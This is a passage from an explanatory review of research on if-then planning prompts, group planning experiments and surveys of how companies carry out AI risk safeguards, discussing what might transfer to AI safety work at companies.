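A trial of flu vaccination better isolated the effect of planning. Milkman, Beshears and colleagues (2011), in *Using Implementation Intentions Prompts to Enhance Influenza Vaccination Rates*, studied a large utility company in the American Midwest that offered free vaccination at work. All 3,272 employees at higher risk from flu received a letter with the times and places of the clinics. Some letters also invited employees to write down the date they planned to go, and others the date and time. Nobody collected what they wrote, so the prompt added no social pressure. The researchers used the clinics' attendance records to see who came.

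Among employees whose letters had no prompt, 33.1% were vaccinated at work. After adjustment for personal characteristics and work site, the prompt for a date and time raised this rate by 4.2 percentage points (confidence interval 0.5 to 7.8). The prompt for a date alone raised it by 1.5 points, which could easily be chance. Among employees whose insurance claims the researchers could check, the date-and-time prompt raised vaccinations at work by 6.0 points and vaccinations anywhere by 5.5, so a few people had only changed where they got vaccinated.

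The fuller prompt helped mainly at sites whose clinic opened on a single day, where the gain was between 7.9 and 9.5 points. At sites with several clinic days, the gain was between 1.7 and 4.3 points and not statistically significant. Milkman and colleagues had not expected this difference, and the two kinds of site may have differed in other ways. Still, it makes sense that a plan would help most where forgetting once means missing the only clinic.

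Two trials of planning prompts for cancer screening found effects of very different sizes. Rogers and colleagues describe one in which nearly 12,000 employees overdue for a colonoscopy received a reminder with a sticky note attached, either blank or with lines for the doctor, clinic and date of the appointment. About seven months later, 6.2% of those with a blank note and 7.2% of those with the planning note had been screened. In the other trial, published in 2000, Sheeran and Orbell asked some women at a rural English medical practice to write down when, where and how they would make an appointment for cervical screening. According to The Behavioral Scientist's glossary, 92% of this group attended within three months, against 69% of the others. That trial had only 114 participants, all from the half of the women contacted who had returned a questionnaire, and both groups were already highly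 motivated.

The bell-curve method that converts effect sizes into shares of people also works in reverse, so it can convert these results into effect sizes, the scale the meta-analyses use.

| Trial | Act | Without planning prompt | With planning prompt | Approximate d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cervical screening, 114 women | Attending screening | 69% | 92% | 0.91 |
| Flu vaccination, 3,272 employees (date and time) | Vaccination at work | 33.1% | 37.1% | 0.11 |
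| Colonoscopy, nearly 12,000 employees | Having the examination | 6.2% | 7.2% | 0.08 |
| Voting, 287,228 people | Voting in a primary | 42.9% | 43.8% | 0.02 |

The effect falls steadily as the trials grow, but the trials also differ in method. The women in the smallest trial wrote a plan. In the three larger trials, the researchers could only offer people a chance to plan, and many ignored the letter or never answered the phone. The low figures therefore measure the effect of prompting a population to plan, which is smaller than the effect of making a plan.

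*The limits of simple implementation intentions* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial with 877 members of a private gym in the Midwest, recruited by email. Half of them filled in a grid of the next two weeks, ticking the day and hour of each visit they planned. They could then add the visits to an online calendar from a follow-up email. The other half filled in the same grid for the previous two weeks. The gym's log-in system recorded actual visits.

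Planners averaged 2.3 gym visits over the two weeks, and the comparison group averaged 2.6. After adjusting for earlier attendance, Carrera and colleagues could rule out a gain of more than 2%, or about a twentieth of a visit. Visits per member had a standard deviation of about three in the two weeks before the trial, so any benefit was at most about d = 0.02.

The members had taken the exercise seriously. Ninety percent planned at least one visit, and they were more than twice as likely to go on days they had planned as on other days. But they planned 7.04 visits on average and made 2.33. The plans predicted when people would go, but planning did not change how often they went. Carrera and colleagues offer several explanations: gym members can always go later, many have settled routines, and plans that are far too ambitious may be weak cues or discourage people once they fall behind. Planning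 did not help even the members who had said they did not schedule their visits or who expected it to help.

By Melum and Martiny-Huenger's definition, the gym grid and the dates and times in the flu letters were calendar entries. The voting script came closest to an if-then plan, because its question about what people would be doing beforehand might have led them to name a cue, such as finishing breakfast. The large trials are therefore good evidence about asking people when they will do something, but weaker evidence about strict if-then plans. Most of the evidence on those plans comes from laboratories or from people's own reports.

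### Results at scale

Planning prompts are one kind of nudge, and DellaVigna and Linos found that nudges in general had much smaller effects in the records of American government nudge units than in academic journals. The units' nudges raised the number of people who acted by 8.0%, compared with 33.4% for those in the journals. Also measured as proportional increases, the planning prompts raised vaccination by about 13% and voting by about 2%.

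Besides selective publication, the gap came mainly from differences in the kind of nudge. Government units often send letters where academic researchers might talk to people in person, and an earlier version of the study, by DellaVigna and Linos, suggests that the units' institutional constraints explain such differences. Academics' involvement did not explain the gap. DellaVigna and Linos also asked people to predict how well the units' nudges had worked. Most overestimated the effects, but people who ran nudges professionally predicted them almost exactly.

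A company that wanted its staff to plan their safety work would, like a nudge unit, probably send everyone a form or template, and some staff would fill it in without much thought. The flu and colonoscopy results are therefore a better guide to what it could expect than the laboratory average.

### Is the effect mostly bias?

The measured benefit of if-then plans could be largely due to which studies get published. The Behavioral Scientist's glossary reports two corrections for publication bias in the 642 tests, and they give very different results. Trim-and-fill checks whether small studies with large effects lack counterparts with small effects, then adds estimates for the studies that seem to be missing. It lowered the average effect only from 0.36 to 0.35. Robust Bayesian meta-analysis combines many statistical models, some that assume publication bias and some that don't, and gives more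 weight to the models that fit the data better. It lowered the average to 0.15, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.22.

If the Bayesian estimate is right, bias accounts for more than half of the published average. The remaining effect is small, but its interval excludes zero. The estimate covers all outcomes, not only behaviour. If bias inflated the behavioural results in the same proportion, the corrected effect on behaviour would be about 0.27 × 0.15 / 0.36 = 0.11, close to the flu trial's result and to the corrected figure of 0.12 for diet. The agreement with the flu trial is some reason to believe the lower estimate, because the trial used a wholly different method.

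Milkman and colleagues list weaknesses in earlier planning studies that would have exaggerated the effect of planning even if every result had been published. In many of them, researchers contacted people in person or by telephone, so social pressure may have caused part of the effect. In others, the people who made plans also received extra information. For example, in an early Yale University study described by Rogers and colleagues, 28% of students got a tetanus vaccination when researchers helped them find a time in their weekly schedule, compared with 3% of those who received only encouragement and information. But the first group also received a campus map and a list of times, so planning may not explain the whole difference.

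Sheeran and colleagues read the evidence more favourably and conclude that if-then plans are useful for managing thoughts, feelings and actions. Part of their case is that, as the theory predicts, the effect is larger when people are highly motivated, when the plan has an if-then form, and when people rehearse it. Bias alone would not obviously produce that pattern, although the laboratory studies that meet those conditions may also be small. *Psychology of Planning* (Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 2025) likewise emphasises which plans work for whom. The laboratory evidence on attention and memory also supports their view, because it shows that plans change something specific in how people respond to a cue.

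These positions are compatible, because a plan can reliably speed up a response in the laboratory and still have a small average effect on whether people eat vegetables or vote, which depends on much else. The evidence no longer supports using the figure of 0.65 as a forecast for any practical programme. Gathering more of the same studies will not settle the matter. Breitwieser and Reinelt cite a meta-analysis of earlier meta-analyses that found an effect of 0.54, with an interval from 0.51 to 0.57, but that narrow interval does not account for a bias that the pooled studies share.

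### When plans help

Plans help people who already want to act. Rogers and colleagues stress that spelling out when, where and how to act does nothing for someone who does not intend to pursue the goal. They add that prompts to plan work better when the intention comes from the person's own values than from outside pressure. Strongly motivated people also tend to plan too little, because they trust their motivation to be enough. Plans therefore help most when people are keen to act but have not yet worked out how. People who have already planned gain little, which is one possible explanation for the voting results in larger households.

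If-then plans should also be for acts that a person can miss the chance to do. Planning prompts worked for a vaccination clinic that opened for one day, but failed for a gym that opened every day. Rogers and colleagues add that prompts are most useful when people are busy or forgetful, and unnecessary when the act is easy. Much safety work at an AI company, such as reading logs or updating a risk assessment, can always wait until next week, like a gym visit. If staff schedule these tasks, the scheduled times may predict when they do them without getting them to do more. Reporting an unexpected event is more urgent, because by the next day the engineer may have forgotten the details or deleted the test run.

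A good cue is one the person will recognize, but it need not be narrow. Bieleke and colleagues describe a study of 133 office workers in the United Kingdom who wanted to be more active. Some linked ten specific obstacles, such as a closed gym, to ways of overcoming them, and others linked the same responses to a single general obstacle, the temptation not to exercise. Two months later, both groups reported more activity, with no difference between them, while a comparison group reported less. People can apparently extend a plan to situations similar to the one they had in mind. Because activity was self-reported, a more cautious reading is that the general cue did no worse than the specific ones.

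Finally, the response has to be within the person's power. A plan cannot supply money, transport, permission or an appointment at a clinic that has none. An engineer can plan to file a report when a test goes wrong, but not to halt a release if only an executive may do that. Nor can a single employee's plan build a secure environment for model weights. Some of these limits might ease if a whole team made the plan together or a company wrote one into its safety framework, although a company has no attention or memory of its own for the plan to work on.

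## Experiments with groups that plan together

Teams and committees make most decisions about AI safeguards, so it matters whether if-then plans work for groups as well as for individuals. Wieber, Thürmer and Gollwitzer (2012), in *Collective Action Control by Goals and Plans*, argued that groups also have a gap between intention and behaviour, and can narrow it by planning together. Experiments with groups of students mostly support this claim, but provide much less evidence about companies.

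By their definition, a group shows this collective gap when it fails to act on an intention it still holds, even though its members are strongly committed to the goal, know what to do and are able to do it. The concept therefore excludes a committee that cannot agree or has no budget.

Wieber and colleagues expected groups to struggle, as individuals do, to get started, stay on course and give up hopeless projects. Members may also hold back because they suspect others of doing less than their share.

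The proposed remedy is a collective if-then plan of the form "If X happens, then we will do Y." Thürmer, Wieber and Gollwitzer (2021) recall in *How can we master the 2020 Coronavirus pandemic?* that they first expected such plans to fail. An ordinary if-then plan leaves no doubt about who will act, and they thought that "we" would bring the doubt back, but their first experiments changed their minds.

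### The kindergarten experiments

The experiments closest to the work of a risk committee concern escalation of commitment, the tendency to keep funding a failing project, or even increase its funding, because stopping would mean admitting a mistake. People at an AI company may feel the same pull when they have spent months training a model and then get worrying test results. *Attenuating the Escalation of Commitment to a Faltering Project in Decision-Making Groups* (Wieber, Thürmer and Gollwitzer, 2015) describes an older experiment in which people put more money into failing research projects only if they had made the earlier funding decisions themselves. Wieber and colleagues therefore had groups plan to take an outsider's view.

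In the first study, 117 students formed 39 groups of three. Each group played a city council committee funding a new kindergarten. In each of three rounds, the members read the latest news separately, discussed it, and agreed unanimously on how much of the round's budget to spend.

| Round | Budget | News | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €350,000 | 4 advantages, 0 drawbacks | A donor has given the land |
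| 2 | €250,000 | 2 advantages, 2 drawbacks | Nobody inspected the land before building began |
| 3 | €350,000 | 1 advantage, 3 drawbacks | There is oil in the sandbox |

The kindergarten needed at least half of each budget to continue as planned, and the council could use the rest to maintain schools and hospitals.

Before they began, all the groups adopted the goal "We want to make the optimal investment decision in each phase!" and learned to judge the project as neutral observers with no responsibility for earlier decisions. Only the wording of this technique differed between groups. In 21 groups the members stated it as another goal, and in 18 they tied it to a cue, starting with "If we are about to make an investment decision". Everyone rehearsed their sentence silently, imagined acting on it and wrote it down twice.

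Both sets of groups spent similar shares of the budget in the first round. In the later rounds, the groups with the if-then plan spent less than they had at the start and less than the groups with only goals, which did not cut their spending after the bad news. The smaller of the two later differences has a d of about 0.7, close to large by convention, but with so few groups the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 1.4.

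The second study gave 46 groups a simpler choice. They could spend any amount, and they knew that spending less than half the budget would only slow the project down. Some groups had no assigned goal, some had the goal of deciding well, and some had that goal and the if-then plan. This time the groups with the plan held their spending steady as the news got worse, while the others increased theirs. In the last round, the groups with the plan spent less than both other sets. Chance alone would produce the difference from the groups without a goal about 4% of the time, and the difference from the groups with only the goal about 8% of the time, which misses the usual cutoff of 5%.

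When researchers gave groups the goal of deciding well, those groups spent about as much as groups without it. This is some of the best evidence for a collective gap, but students without the goal reported trying just as hard to decide well, so the researchers may have told people to do what they were already doing.

The evidence that the if-then wording matters comes only from the first study, which had 39 groups. In the second, only the groups with the plan learned to think like neutral observers, so either the technique or the wording could explain the result.

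The plan also had a limited effect on what the committees decided. No group in either study spent less than half the budget in any round, so no committee slowed the project, let alone stopped it. In 2012 the researchers wrote that the right response to the bad news was to abandon the kindergarten. In 2015 they argued that spending the minimum was sensible, because nothing showed the project was doomed. Either way, the experiments show groups becoming more restrained, but they don't show a group refusing to proceed, which is the hardest job of a release committee.

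### Facts that only one member knows

A committee can also decide badly because only one member knows the decisive fact. In one study, medical teams got about a third of their diagnoses wrong when only one member had been told the crucial symptoms, and none wrong when every member knew them.

In *A Self-regulation Perspective on Hidden-profile Problems*, Thürmer, Wieber and Gollwitzer (2014) gave 28 groups of three students problems of this kind, such as choosing whom to hire. The best candidate had nine advantages, but each member knew only three of them, and each member's notes made a worse candidate look best. All the groups intended to go over the advantages of the options they had not favoured. Half of them also planned to do this when they picked up the decision sheet. Each student earned €2.50 for every correct group decision.

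Groups with the if-then plan solved 5 of 42 such problems (12%), and the others solved none. When everyone knew most of the key facts from the start, 27 of the 28 groups chose correctly.

In a companion experiment, 51 students working alone watched a scripted discussion in which every fact came up. Of those with the plan, 48% chose the best candidate, compared with 18% of the others. The gap between 48% and the 12% in the live groups suggests that much of the difficulty is getting people to mention what they know. A plan to review the evidence cannot help a group consider a test result that an engineer never reported.

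A good leader may improve a group's decisions as much as a plan does. Thürmer, Wieber and Gollwitzer (2020), in *Management in times of crisis*, describe an unpublished experiment in which an actor posing as a group member either took notes or led the discussion and reminded the others of the goal and the reward. A leader and a collective if-then plan each improved decisions, with no detectable difference between their effects.

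### Cooperation and effort

Thürmer, Wieber and Gollwitzer (2020), in *Strategic Self-Regulation in Groups*, studied what people do when helping their group costs them money. They used a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by being selfish but both do better if neither is. The 134 students each ran an imaginary airline and chose between standard and discount prices. If both airlines kept standard prices, each might earn 6. If both offered discounts, each would earn 4. If only one did, it would earn 8 and its rival 3. Students chose alone and anonymously, and received a few euros based on one of their choices.

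In an airline pricing game, some students planned that, when they were about to decide, "we" would make sure that their alliance of airlines earned the most. They kept standard prices against other members of the alliance in an average of 4.80 of 8 rounds, compared with 2.33 for students with a neutral plan and 2.48 for students who planned to put their own airline first. Adopting the goal of maximizing the alliance's revenue without this plan made no significant difference. The "we" plan did not significantly increase cooperation with airlines outside the alliance, or in an investment game with the same structure that the students had not planned for.

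The evidence on effort is weaker. Thürmer, Wieber and Gollwitzer (2017), in *Planning and Performance in Small Groups*, asked groups of three to hold up a heavy ball for as long as they could, then again after making a plan to ignore the pain. They analysed 47 groups.

| Sentence the group adopted | First round (seconds) | Second round (seconds) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I" goal | 191 | 142 | −49 |
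| "I" if-then plan | 213 | 182 | −31 |
| "We" goal | 194 | 176 | −18 |
| "We" if-then plan | 140 | 160 | +20 |

Groups with if-then plans improved more between rounds than groups with goals. But the groups with the collective plan had started far behind, before they made any plans, and a group that does unusually badly once tends to do better the next time. In the second round, the groups with the collective plan still gave up sooner than those with only a collective goal.

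A follow-up study with 38 groups compared collective and individual plans when members could talk and when they could not. Groups with a collective plan did better than the others when members could talk, and groups with individual plans did better than the others when members could not. If this holds for office work, collective plans would work better for a committee that meets than for one that approves releases by email.

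In one study, fourth-grade children scored more points on a shared puzzle when each had planned to hand over certain pieces as soon as they saw them, though the plans were worded with "I" rather than "we". In another, students on an imaginary shopping trip for a group dinner chose fewer unplanned items when they had a collective if-then plan to take only what the group needed.

### Limits of the experiments

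The participants were nearly all students. The live-group experiments each analysed between 28 and 47 groups, and samples this small produce unstable estimates. The same three researchers ran almost all of the experiments, so there has been little independent checking.

The stakes were low. The kindergarten committees received the same payment whatever they decided, and they had no rival trying to open a kindergarten first. The airline game had rivals and used real money, but only a few euros were at stake.

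Another difference is that the groups used their plans almost at once, after about five minutes of planning, while a committee that adopts a plan in January may not need it until October, when some of its members may have left. The researchers also wrote the plans and included a cue they knew would appear. Companies would have to write their own and guess what warning signs a future model might show.

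Thürmer and colleagues acknowledge that none of their studies involved experienced decision-makers or complex real situations. They reply that many students will go on to make important decisions and that some of the experiments paid participants for good choices. They also cite a study of nurses in which collective planning predicted how well a workplace health programme worked, but that study was correlational. In their article on management teams, they say that the laboratory work leaves open whether their model holds in the field or for whole organizations.

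### What might transfer to a company

Four conditions seem to matter for whether a plan works: a clear cue, someone with the authority to act, shared motivation, and no personal gain from breaking the plan. The table marks which combinations researchers have tested and which rest on inference.

| Condition | Staff member | Committee | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clear cue | Tested: people notice a planned cue more readily | Tested: student groups used the moment of decision as a cue | Inference: someone has to watch for the cue and report it |
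| A member with authority to act | Partly tested: stronger intentions change behaviour more when people control the act | Inference: every student group controlled its own budget | Inference: those who see a warning may be unable to stop a release |
| Shared motivation | Tested, for the person's own motivation: plans help more when people are keen to act | Partly tested: a plan raised cooperation only within the group | Inference: departments may want different things |
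| No gain from defecting | Partly tested: students dropped a planned response when it cost them money | Partly tested: students deciding alone gave up small sums for their group | Inference: rivals stand outside the group |

The cue is the easiest condition for a committee to meet, because its own meetings can serve as the cue. A release committee could plan that whenever it is about to vote on a model, it will judge the test results as if other people had approved the training. This is nearly the kindergarten plan, although professionals with careers at stake might respond differently from students. Other cues are harder to catch. Odd behaviour in a test may appear only in one engineer's logs, and a plan rehearsed by the committee won't help the engineer notice it. The airline game also suggests that plans are narrow, so a plan for deciding on new models may not help the committee decide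 whether to give an existing model internet access.

The researchers' early doubt about "we" might return when a group lacks the authority to carry out its own plan. In the kindergarten experiments, everyone sat at one table, and agreeing on a figure completed the task. In a company, a committee may vote for a delay that other people have to enforce, and the plan "we will delay the release" doesn't specify who they are. The management article *Get Your Team to Do What It Says Its Going to Do* (2015) recommends assigning each step to a person, as in "When it's Monday morning, Jane will detail our current expenses". The advice is sensible, but the article does not test it against a plan worded with "we", and by the strict definition its example is closer to a calendar entry than an if-then plan.

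A company, unlike a person, can also give the next decision to neutral observers instead of asking the people who approved a project to imagine that they are neutral. Wieber and colleagues mention this remedy and call it far-reaching. Their own plan is an easier substitute, which a company may not need if it can afford an independent reviewer with the power to refuse a release.

Shared motivation came easily to the students in the second kindergarten study, who said they identified with their group and were trying hard, and who had nothing to lose if the project shrank. But on a release committee, the head of product may want to launch while the head of security wants to delay. A collective plan assumes that members have already settled such disagreements. It also depends on everyone's commitment, so a member who never accepted the goal can defeat the plan by staying silent when the cue appears.

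The airline game is the only one of these experiments in which keeping to the plan cost people money, but it did not test the hardest cases. Students decided alone, so the game does not show how a committee would choose. Thürmer and colleagues cite research suggesting that groups find it harder than individuals to put the common good first, partly because members can more easily justify greed to one another. The students also learned the results only at the end, so they never watched a rival profit from their restraint. Even under these easier conditions, students with the collective plan chose the selfish option in 40% of rounds.

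A company that delays a model can see its losses week by week, and they are far greater than those in an experiment. Its competitors are also more like the airlines outside the alliance, and the plan made no significant difference to cooperation with those airlines. A company's plan might therefore strengthen cooperation among its own staff without making the company more willing to hold back while other developers go ahead.

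## Surveys and interviews in companies that use or build AI

The experiments on group planning involved students who had little to lose. Researchers study companies mostly by asking employees what their employer does or by reading what the employer publishes. Managers report acting on most of the AI risks that concern them, though less often on the risk that a system does something unintended. Companies' public documents show far fewer safeguards than managers report. Interviews suggest why measures stall after a company has agreed to them, and the reasons have little to do with forgetting. Most of these companies use AI systems rather than develop them, so they typically worry about wrong answers and data leaks, not the theft of a powerful model.

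### Which risks companies mitigate

The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed about 500 organizations between December 2025 and January 2026. The respondents were responsible for AI governance, risk management or AI investment, or had expertise in them, according to McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026). They said which AI risks they considered relevant and which ones their organization was actively mitigating. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly review of the field by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, reports the answers for each risk and compares them with an earlier round, labelling the two rounds 2024 and 2025.

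| Risk | Relevant, 2025 | Mitigated, 2025 | Difference in points, 2025 | Difference in points, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 74% | 71% | 3 | 5 |
| Cybersecurity | 72% | 61% | 11 | 13 |
| Regulatory compliance | 63% | 53% | 10 | 13 |
| Personal privacy | 54% | 44% | 10 | 14 |
| Intellectual property infringement | 51% | 40% | 11 | 19 |
| Autonomous or unintended actions | 44% | 29% | 15 | not asked |
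| Organizational reputation | 37% | 29% | 8 | 14 |
| Explainability | 36% | 23% | 13 | 14 |
| Equity and fairness | 30% | 22% | 8 | 5 |
| Resource misuse | 27% | 18% | 9 | not asked |
| Workforce displacement | 16% | 11% | 5 | 8 |
| Environmental impact | 14% | 6% | 8 | 12 |
| National security | 12% | 6% | 6 | 7 |
| Physical safety | 7% | 5% | 2 | −3 |
| Political stability | 4% | 3% | 1 | 4 |

If 44% of organizations consider unintended actions relevant and 29% mitigate them, at least 15% of organizations recognize the risk without acting on it. The share is higher if some organizations mitigate the risk without considering it relevant. Some did this with physical safety risks in 2024, when 9% reported mitigating them but only 6% considered them relevant.

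If no organization did this in 2025, then 4% of those concerned about inaccuracy were doing nothing about it, compared with 34% of those concerned about unintended actions. Both figures are lower than the 47% of people who failed to act on their health intentions, even though calling a risk relevant is a weaker commitment than intending to act. Companies may be better than individuals at following through, but a manager can also call almost any effort mitigation, whereas it is clear whether a person attended a screening appointment.

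Organizations may mitigate inaccuracy most often because it harms them directly, as when a wrong answer loses them a customer, whereas the people harmed by an unfair or unexplained decision are usually outsiders. Inaccuracy is also easier to work on, since staff can compare a system's answers with known correct ones. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The difference between the share of organizations that considered a risk relevant and the share that mitigated it shrank for most risks between the two rounds, but not always because organizations did more. For intellectual property, it fell from 19 points to 11, mainly because fewer respondents considered the risk relevant (57% in 2024, 51% in 2025). Mitigation rose by only 2 points, which could be chance in a sample of this size. For privacy, the difference narrowed even though reported mitigation fell by 2 points,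 because concern fell by 6.

### Policies and obstacles

The share of organizations with no policy on responsible AI fell from 24% to 11% between the two rounds. Responsible AI usually refers to practices meant to keep AI systems safe, fair and accountable. These figures come from a question about the effects of such policies, which let respondents answer that their organization had none. Policies have become common, but many have apparently changed little. A quarter of respondents said their policies had reduced AI incidents, and a fifth reported no significant effect. Sixteen percent said the policies had slowed product launches, and 19% said they had sped them up.

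Respondents most often named gaps in knowledge and training as a main obstacle to responsible-AI measures (59%), followed by budget and other resource constraints (48%), regulatory uncertainty (41%) and technical limitations (38%). Fewer named organizational resistance (26%) or a lack of executive support (14%).

Respondents could have used "knowledge" to mean awareness of a risk, such as knowing that AI systems can leak data, or the skill to address it, such as being able to test for a leak. They probably meant skill, since most already considered the common risks relevant. The distinction matters because, in studies of individuals, information about a danger changed behaviour little, while people's confidence that they could do something about it made a larger difference.

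Budget limits and regulatory uncertainty may stop companies at different points between recognizing a risk and putting a visible safeguard in place. A company's intentions consist partly of its budget, so a company that adopts a policy without funding it has only half formed the intention to act. Regulatory uncertainty gives a company a reason to put off deciding until it knows what the law will require.

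The respondents may not be the best judges of why measures stall. Many of them run AI governance or decide on the investment, so blaming a lack of executive support could mean criticizing themselves or their superiors, whereas blaming a training gap criticizes nobody in particular.

### What public documents show

*Responsible AI in practice* (2026), by the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, is the largest study of companies' own documents. It examined public material from 2,972 companies in 11 sectors, including annual reports, privacy policies and web pages on AI, and found much less evidence of safeguards than managers report.

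| What the public material shows | Share of companies |
|---|---|
| An AI strategy or guidelines | 43.7% |
| Oversight of AI by the board or a committee | 40% |
| A team or other resource for AI governance | 31% |
| Any kind of AI impact assessment | 28% |
| Adherence to a named AI governance framework | 13% |
| A policy that a human oversees AI systems | 12.4% |
| A formal registry of AI models | 2.7% |

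An impact assessment is a study of the harm a system might do, and a model registry is a list of the AI models a company has. The shares in the table fall as it moves roughly from statements of purpose to working tools. The launch announcement, the UN Innovation Network's *Responsible AI in practice*, puts the figure for governance frameworks at one company in ten, but the report's key statistics put it at 13%.

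The researchers had a language model read the documents, record a practice only where the text explicitly showed it, and mark anything ambiguous or missing as insufficient information. Analysts spot-checked at least 10% of the sample, and companies could correct or add to their entries. Under these rules, the remaining 72% of companies had published nothing that clearly described an impact assessment. Some may have done assessments and kept them private.

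This caveat is easily lost. In *The human cost of the AI governance gap*, a summary of the study for the foundation that ran it, Fowler (2026) wrote that 72% of companies "conduct no AI impact assessments". The study found only that these companies do not report such assessments, and some may conduct them without reporting them.

The shares are also low partly because the researchers chose companies mainly by sector, size and country, not by how much AI the companies used. An electricity supplier that has bought one chatbot has little need for a model registry. The figures for companies that evidently govern AI are more informative. Among the 836 that reported an impact assessment, only 28.7% also reported a policy on human oversight, so most publicly described a way to find problems but no policy on who would intervene.

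About 60% of companies worth $50 billion or more had a public AI strategy, compared with 33% of those worth under $2 billion. Large companies have bigger compliance departments, but they also have bigger communications departments, and the documents they publish reflect the work of both.

The managers' survey overstates how common safeguards are, because managers have reason to describe their employer favourably and organizations with someone responsible for AI governance are probably ahead of the rest. The document study understates it, because documents leave out everything a company keeps to itself. The real frequency probably lies between the two, but that range is too wide to settle how large the problem is.

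### How to ask a better question

*Responsible AI in the Global Context* (Reuel, Connolly and colleagues, 2024) set a stricter standard for what counts as acting on a risk. It surveyed top executives at 1,000 organizations in February and March 2024, excluding companies with annual revenue below about $500 million. Executives chose the risks relevant to their use of AI, then said how far their company had implemented specific measures against each one, such as red teaming (having people attack a system to find its weaknesses) or reducing bias.

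Each measure scored 100 if the company had fully put it into operation and 0 otherwise, and the company's operational score was the average. A retailer that had completed four of ten relevant measures and was piloting the other six would score 40. That would put it in the third of five levels, where most measures are still partial or new. In the McKinsey survey, the same retailer could truthfully say that it was actively mitigating all its risks.

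Reuel and colleagues found significant progress, along with gaps in implementation that could increase the public's exposure to risk. They also cite a 2022 survey in which 52% of companies practised some responsible AI, mostly on a limited scale. These results are only a loose baseline, because Reuel and colleagues included only companies that had identified AI risks or expected regulation, and they scored answers differently from McKinsey. The difference between the two surveys' figures therefore doesn't measure progress.

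Executives answered questions only about measures for risks they had named, so a careless company that recognized few risks had fewer measures to fall short on and could score higher than a careful one.

Some of the organizations that run these surveys gain from finding a problem. AvePoint, which sells software for managing company data, commissioned Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026). The report found that the share of organizations unable to tell whether staff use unapproved AI tools rose from 6.3% to 17.6% in a year, and that organizations are therefore seeking a "trust layer" for AI. McKinsey and Accenture, where several of Reuel's co-authors worked, both advise companies on AI. The figures may well be right, but a vendor chooses which questions to ask and which answers to publicize.

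Small samples are another problem. In the McKinsey survey, the share of organizations that rated their response to AI incidents as excellent fell from 28% to 18%. But only 8% of organizations had reported an incident, about 40 in the latest round, so a difference of ten percentage points is about four organizations.

### Why agreed measures stall

In interviews, people can explain what happened to a measure that everyone had supported, although interviews cannot show how common a problem is. Three explanations recur: pressure to launch, tasks that nobody is responsible for, and ethics staff without authority.

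Alessia Vlasceanu, a researcher at the University of Manchester, interviewed AI and software engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research. According to the university's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026), the engineers readily identified risks such as inaccurate outputs and unfair automated decisions. Many also described safeguards they wanted but felt unable to put in place, blaming deadlines, commercial pressure, tick-box compliance and rewards for speed over rigour. Vlasceanu added that raising concerns hurt engineers professionally, and that more training for individual engineers would not solve the problem.

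That conclusion seems to contradict the managers who named knowledge as the main obstacle. Managers may see teams that don't know how to test a system, while engineers who do know how see a schedule with no time for testing. Each group may also prefer the explanation that puts the responsibility on someone else.

In *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed 26 people whose jobs included responsible-AI projects. The interviewees most commonly struggled with a lack of accountability, poorly informed trade-offs against performance, and incentives that worked against responsible AI, in organizations that acted only under outside pressure. The paper also cites earlier research on software teams that release a minimal product quickly and improve it later. Slow safety checks do not fit easily into this way of working.

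Competition can make this worse even when nobody abandons their principles. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026), a comparative case study, describes companies that keep their ethics reviews and public commitments, which may be sincere, but let them lose influence over what the company develops. The study distinguishes this from ethics washing, in which a company uses the language of ethics mainly for show. This fits the airline game, where the students' collective plan had no significant effect on how they treated outside rivals.

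Even senior leaders, who have less reason to complain, describe a preference for speed. The Institute of Business Ethics and Acteon, a workplace training company, interviewed leaders in ethics, AI and technology roles about how their organizations use generative AI. *Why Good AI Principles Don't Always Change Behaviour* (CheckPoint eLearning, 2026) reports that some said adopting AI seemed to matter more than using it responsibly, and some also recognized that they had no clear way to check what staff were doing with it. Many pointed to a lack of training in thinking critically about AI outputs, but Acteon has a commercial interest in that finding. The admissions about adoption and checking are more persuasive because they reflect badly on the leaders who made them.

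Safeguards and commercial success do not always conflict. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people, found that respondents who attributed at least 5% of their organization's operating profit to AI, and called its value significant, reported working to mitigate more risks than other respondents did. Only 92 respondents met both criteria. The pattern may also arise because well-run companies are better at both profiting from AI and managing its risks, or because companies that use more AI have more risks to mitigate.

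#### Tasks without an owner

In the AI Index survey, 5% of organizations had no department with primary responsibility for AI governance, down from 9%. The responsible department was most often information security (21%), followed by risk and compliance (19%) and dedicated AI governance roles (17%). McKinsey found that organizations that clearly assigned responsibility, particularly to AI governance or internal audit and ethics teams, averaged 2.6 on its four-point scale of responsible AI maturity, compared with 1.8 for those without an accountable department.

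The comparison is weaker than it looks because the lower average comes from only about 25 organizations, 5% of roughly 500. The maturity score also includes governance as one of its five measures, so a company with no owner is likely to lose points for that.

A company can also put a department in charge of AI governance without making anyone responsible for a particular task. Suppose a bank's security team is in charge of AI, and its policy requires a fairness test before each release. The data scientists assume that the security team will run the test, and the security team assumes that it only has to file the result, so nobody runs it even though everyone supports the policy. Only 15.4% of the companies in the document study said that they could trace the ethical effects of their AI systems to a responsible person or organization, though others may be able to do so and not have mentioned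 it.

Some practitioners place ethical responsibility outside the company. *From Values to Frameworks* (2026) reports interviews with people who work on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Many of them reasoned from the law, company policy or their business role instead of from ethics. The researchers sorted the arguments into three groups, centred on customers, design and ethics. People who argued from the customer's side often saw AI tools as neutral and held the user responsible for using them ethically. Someone who thinks this way may not add safeguards because they see that as someone else's job.

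#### Ethics staff without authority

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), a qualitative study of people who work on AI ethics in technology companies, describes employees who have to rely on personal influence because they have little formal power. The researchers call them ethics entrepreneurs. They have to persuade product teams one at a time, in companies that prioritize products and product metrics. Many take on personal risk by doing so, and the risk may be especially high for people from marginalized backgrounds.

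An employee may firmly intend to add a safeguard and have a detailed plan and the skill to carry it out. The company may still have formed no such intention, because nobody with the power to delay a product has agreed. Attendees at a workshop that Rakova and colleagues held on their early findings proposed veto powers at several levels of an organization, which would address this problem directly.

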